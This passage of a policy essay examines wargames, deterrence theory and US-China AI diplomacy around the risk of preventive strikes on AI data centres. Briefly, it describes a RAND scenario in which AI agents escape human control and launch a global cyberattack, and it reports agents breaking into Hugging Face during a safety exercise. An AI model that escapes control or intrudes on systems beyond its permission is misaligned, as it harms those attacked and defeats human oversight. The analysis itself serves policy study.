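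*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players acted as senior officials advising the president, and someone playing the national security adviser led the discussion. In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

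Many of the players' ideas would have sped up American AI without interfering with China's. They often wanted more investment and looser energy regulation, and they looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether claims about AGI were true and whether the first country to get it would have a lasting advantage.

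Players who expected AGI to give its first owner a lasting lead gave more serious thought to measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself favoured speeding up American progress or acting against China's, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

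"Actions to counter China's AI progress" could mean tighter export controls as easily as sabotage, so these results are not evidence that experienced Americans would choose to bomb Chinese data centres. They do support Mueller's view that beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts, because the players all had the same intelligence report and still disagreed about whether to confront China or make a deal with it.

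Some players' urgency is more worrying. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, which are slow partly because several agencies have to check the evidence. The presidential advisers who most wanted to act might therefore scrutinize the evidence least, even though nobody had yet confirmed that the technology was important.

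### When nobody knows who attacked

Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, began with a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four sessions the players favoured very different responses depending on whom they blamed. Some of these responses were incompatible, because an attack by China might call for retaliation while an attack by a rogue AI might call for China's help.

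This matters for MAIM, in which much of the sabotage would be anonymous. Even if an anonymous attack ruins a training run, the victim still has to decide how to respond, and might retaliate against the wrong country. An ally would find that decision even harder, because it would probably have to rely on the victim's account of who was responsible.

### Games in which laggards attack

In Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of advanced AI that a group of academics has been refining since 2019, some players run governments and others run companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes took military action to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers said their concern about this had grown over time.

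The games' results seem to conflict with the view of Burdette and Demelash, who think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The rules of a game may explain part of the difference. If everyone knows that the game ends that afternoon and one team is about to win, the losing team has nothing to lose by attacking, whereas a real Chinese government would still have a country to protect afterward. But if Chinese leaders believed that an American superintelligence would end their rule, they might also feel that they had little to lose.

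The developers based their conclusions mostly on what facilitators remembered from dozens of games. People tend to remember games that led to war better than games of cautious diplomacy, so "sometimes" could mean rather seldom. The facilitators also reported that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. This is consistent with calculations about rebuilding data centres, but it isn't independent support, because the designers would have had to write a similar assumption into the rules.

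### Taiwan wargames and the bases in Japan

*The First Battle of the Next War*, by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham (CSIS, January 2023), describes the best-known wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It covers 24 runs of an invasion set in 2026, which were not about AI. The invasion failed in most runs, but both sides lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft within weeks.

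Japan was the most important ally. According to the study, American fighter aircraft could not take part effectively without American bases there. This gave Chinese players an obvious reason to attack the bases, and most of the American and Japanese aircraft lost were destroyed on the ground by Chinese missiles. Japan typically lost more than 100 combat aircraft and 26 warships.

These results suggest that China would probably attack the bases once American aircraft were flying from them. But the designers generally assumed that Japan would let the United States use the bases and would fight if China attacked its territory. The games therefore show how valuable the bases are to each side, but not how likely a Japanese prime minister is to approve their use.

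The same caution applies to how the war starts. In the CSIS games, China had already decided to invade. If it only fired missiles at Taiwan's chip factories, there would be no invasion fleet to sink. American aircraft would have much less to do from Japanese bases, so Washington might not ask to use the bases.

The 2023 games also excluded nuclear weapons. CSIS and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added them in a later series, *Confronting Armageddon*, which they ran 15 times. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the Chinese team faced a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The ally that does most to defeat the invasion may therefore also increase the risk of nuclear use.

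### How far to trust a handful of games

Six sessions are too few to rule out even a fairly common outcome. If players would choose a strike in 30% of crises like Two Moonshots, the chance that none of six independent groups would choose one is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Real sessions are also not fully independent, because the same organisation writes the scenario and invites players from similar circles.

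The organisers also decide what the crisis is about. In Two Moonshots, players had to respond to a Chinese programme and then to an American company's success, and could do so in many ways. CNAS has proposed an exercise on intervening to block a Chinese AGI, which would begin much closer to the use of force. Players might choose force more often simply because the exercise seemed to be about force.

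Most of the players in these exercises are American, and in RAND's AGI scenarios China's decisions come from a script. American experts can play Chinese leaders, as they have in many wargames, but they may give China the fears and red lines that Americans expect it to have. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used RAND's method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played a cabinet. The exercises gave useful experience to governments that might have to decide whether to help the United States, but the crisis they practised was an AI-enabled incident, not a strike on a data centre.

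### The public and the players

Survey results and exercise results are difficult to compare directly because respondents and players do different tasks. A respondent reads a few paragraphs and says whether to attack or intervene. A player can ask how good the intelligence is, suggest a milder option and hear a colleague explain how China might retaliate. This discussion should make players more cautious than the public, and RAND's players did spend much of their time asking for better information. Intelligence Rising shows that discussion does not always make players more cautious.

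The public and RAND's players also seem to respond to different things. A treaty strongly influences the public, through loyalty and reputation, even when the stakes are low. RAND's players disagreed mainly about whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Most voters have no firm opinion on that technical question, so they would probably rely heavily on their leaders when judging a strike against Chinese AI, and those leaders may be as divided as RAND's players were.

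Once China or the United States had hit back, voters would have more familiar things to judge, including damaged bases, dead soldiers and perhaps an ally's request for help under a treaty. The survey experiments suggest that public pressure for a wider war would be greatest at this point, even if most people had opposed the first strike.

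## Proposals for making a strike less likely

Most proposals for avoiding a wider war focus on preventing the first strike. They try to make a frightened government less willing to attack, usually by giving it less reason to fear its rival's AI or less hope of destroying that AI.

### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if it easily could. The United States could still build the AI and gain the advantage, but it would have to overcome the commitment problem, since rivals may doubt that it would keep its promise once it had that advantage.

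Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI makes this promise especially hard to believe. The first is the "power shift problem": a penalty that looks huge today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second is the "type shift problem": a government's intentions can change. China might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what the current one would want once domination became possible.

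A government can try to make a promise credible by accepting some cost, which political scientists call a costly signal. One method is to tie its own hands, for example by promising restraint in public so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from trampling. If trampling China were worth 100 to such a government and the penalty were 10, it would still gain 90 by breaking its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if they benefited, and a country that dominated all the others would have less reason to care what they thought.

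Spending money up front is an even weaker signal of peaceful intentions. Such spending normally tells a rival something because a sincere government is willing to pay more for a signal than an insincere one. Here the aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding a Chinese attack, because an attack would end its chance to dominate. It would pay whatever a sincere government would pay, wait until it had the advantage, and then use it against China. Continuing payments, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, have the same weakness if the government must make them regardless of how it behaves.

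Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a government can recover by behaving well. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The gains from attacking might still exceed the value of the chips, and the United States might try to take them back by force, though it would then be attacking two countries at once. It is also hard to see who would volunteer to be the host, since a small country that held a large share of American compute would have good reason to fear both sides.

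The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, or AI that refuses to help anyone carry out an attack. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. China would also have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking chips throughout the United States. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

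For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their AI should behave, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes and secret weapons programmes. The details would matter, since an earlier bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as one lasting more than a week, but a first strike with AI-designed weapons might be over in an hour. These measures could also backfire, because China might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

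Alliances complicate the promise further. Patell and Guest note that the American government partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as defending another country, and that a future government could excuse trampling in the same way. If the promise made an exception for defending allies, it might therefore do little to reassure China, but leaving the exception out would alarm Japan.

### Why a rival's doubts help

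Reassurance is hardest if China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and that the United States wants to abuse it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less sure, and that this makes reassurance easier.

Suppose China would lose 100 units if the United States gained an AI advantage and abused it, and 30 units in a preventive war that was sure to stop the American programme. China would attack if it thought the chance of the larger loss was above 30%. If China were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the United States would have to persuade it that the chance of abuse was below 30%, and a rival would be hard to persuade.

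Now suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 70% chance that the United States would get it if it is. The chance that the United States gets the advantage is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. China will hold back as long as it puts the chance of abuse below about 71%, because 0.42 × 0.71 is roughly 30%. The promise no longer has to be very convincing, and it may not have to last forever if China expects to catch up eventually.

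Doubt restrains an attacker less when it would lose little by attacking, as in the mistaken attacks Debs and Monteiro describe. If China could stop the American programme with a cyberattack, and would lose only a twentieth as much from the attack as from being trampled, a 5% chance of being trampled would be enough to justify it. Doubt about American AI therefore protects much better against open war than against deniable sabotage.

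A more serious weakness is that the promise covers only a rival's survival, so it would not remove the fear of worse bargains that Fearon describes. But a rival that fears a smaller loss has less reason to risk war. If China expected to lose 40 instead of 100, it would need to be more than 75% sure of that loss before it made sense to fight a war in which it would lose 30.

Some Americans would object to any concessions to China. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would make them for its own benefit, since even a war it won could be ruinous. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

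### Making a strike pointless

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called "AGI Rideout", which aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. It does not aim to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive attacks, and it would develop ways to counter its rivals' new AI-enabled weapons.

The first measure would give China less to gain from a strike. In the earlier example of a limited strike, an 80% chance of success gave the attacker an expected gain of 0.4 at a cost of 0.1. If spare chips and dispersed sites cut the chance of success to 15%, the expected gain would fall to 0.075, less than the cost, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. The second measure could also restrain the United States, because a country that can cope with a rival's new weapons has less reason to bomb the laboratories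 that might develop them. This matters if Burdette and Demelash are right that the leader is the more likely attacker.

Mazarr also proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He doubts the two countries trust each other enough for promises to solve the problem, but thinks the promises could be a basis for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who want to use AI to make biological weapons. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes.

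Much of his confidence comes from his view of the technology. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that neither country ever faces a single moment when it must strike or submit. He also says that neither could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. That may be true of a whole country's AI industry, but an attacker might settle for hitting the few largest training sites.

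Mazarr concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change how both governments think. If one appeared, resilience might make things worse, because it would protect the project that frightened the rival and, like strong cybersecurity, leave the rival only drastic ways to stop it. A resilience programme would therefore be safer if it also limited what the protected data centres could do, since promises of restraint and concrete walls don't set such limits.

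### Remote sites, agreed thresholds and inspection

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the MAIM paper, suggests building data centres far from cities. If a missile killed a few technicians instead of thousands of residents, the attacked country's government would find it easier to respond with restraint. Remote locations are practical for new training sites, but less so for data centres that need to be near their users.

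Remote siting also makes an attack more tempting, because a president might order a strike on a building in the desert that he would never order on one in a suburb. Supporters of MAIM may not mind, since they want the threat to be believable, but anyone who mainly wants to prevent strikes has less reason to favor remote sites. Losing its best AI project would be a national emergency for a country even if nobody died, so distance from cities would probably save lives more reliably than it would prevent a war.

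Outsiders can't easily see when a company crosses Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, AI that builds its own successors. Two governments could instead agree on a numerical limit, such as the amount of compute in a single training run, which would reduce the guesswork. But the limit could also become an excuse for war, because a state that attacked after its rival exceeded it would claim to be enforcing the agreement. To lower this risk, the agreement could require a state to first demand an explanation and an inspection, and allow more drastic steps only if the rival refused.

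Inspecting a data centre, however, can make it harder to protect. An inspector who comes to check what it is training also learns where the power lines enter, how the cooling works and which halls hold the chips, and an attacker could use that information to choose targets. Iran's government gives much the same reason for keeping inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites.

Mazarr includes concealment and dispersal among his ways of making AI resilient, but a nervous rival would want to be sure that no data centres are hidden. If the United States hid some of its compute, it would find it almost impossible to give the assurance that Patell and Guest describe, that there are no secret systems.

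Some kinds of protection make an attack less useful without stopping a rival from counting chips. Examples are thick walls, air defences, spare transformers and a distant backup of the model weights. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear missiles. In 1972 they agreed not to use deliberate concealment to stop each other from checking missile limits by satellite, while still keeping missiles in hardened silos. Their submarines hid at sea, but each side could count the other's by satellite while they were being built.

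AI is harder to count than submarines because companies can copy models and reassign chips without any visible change. Patell and Guest add that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so passing an inspection proves little about how the model will behave later. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests having AI systems carry out inspections and report only a brief verdict, which would protect commercial secrets. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and the methods for checking such claims are still at an early stage.

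### A treaty enforced by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believes that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In a 2023 essay for Time, he called for an international ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike, and that nuclear-armed countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce the ban.

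MIRI researchers, including Aaron Scher and David Abecassis, proposed a detailed agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the compute used in training, banned research towards superintelligence and monitored clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Members could act against states that endangered the agreement, if necessary by disabling their hardware.

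The proposal threatens force, but it could make a strike less likely. Under MAIM, each country fears that the other will get ahead and decides for itself when to attack. A treaty that worked would bar either country from getting ahead, and inspectors would look for violations long before anyone had a dangerous system.

A coalition could prevent a general war or divide the world into opposing blocs, depending mainly on who stays out. If both the United States and China belonged, a smaller country that defied the ban would struggle to find a powerful protector. The Security Council could also authorise force, which would remove the main legal objection to a preventive strike. In 1990 it authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Soviet Union voted in favour, China abstained, and no great power fought for Iraq. But Iraq had invaded another country, and governments might be slower to agree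 on bombing a country for training an AI.

If a coalition included the United States and its allies but not China, China would see a group of hostile states that had agreed in advance to attack its data centres. Leeds found that states were more likely to start disputes when allies had promised to support an attack, so the agreement could make its members more willing to strike. China would also have strong reason to seek similar promises from Russia.

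The hardest case is a great power that joins and then cheats. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a coalition with both superpowers there is a 20% chance that a small country defies the ban, a 50% chance that the members then bomb it, and a 2% chance that this leads to a war between great powers. The combined risk is 0.2%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that China or the United States cheats, a 10% chance that the others respond with a strike, and a 50% chance that the strike leads to such a war. This adds 0.25%, more than the first risk, even though a superpower is much less likely to cheat than a small country is to defy the ban. If China never joins and keeps building, the 5% becomes 100% and this second risk rises to 5%.

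A superpower might cheat on a ban because it expected the others to be unwilling to bomb a nuclear-armed state. Supporters of a ban can answer that no government would secretly build something it expected to kill its own people. This answer works if leaders share Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence, but most apparently do not. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

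### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are much closer to agreeing on a hotline than on a treaty. Their first official talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

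The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations. Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November.

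Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of AI talks that month.

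Bessent said after the talks that the presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how it would work or who would check compliance. In China's more general account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The agreement could help prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but it would not prevent a deliberate strike on a data centre, which a president would presumably order personally.

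The incident channel could be more useful. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If similar agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have blamed the American government, and a quick warning from Washington could have helped calm the crisis. RAND's players faced the same difficulty when deciding whether China or a rogue AI was behind a cyberattack.

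The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents will not work until each government learns of incidents in its own country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on. The recipient would also have to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the sabotage of a rival's training run could use the channel to call it an accident.

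Neither government has publicly made the promise Mazarr recommends, to leave the other's AI programme alone. They are also still competing over hardware. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the American government tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China objected. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent telling CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
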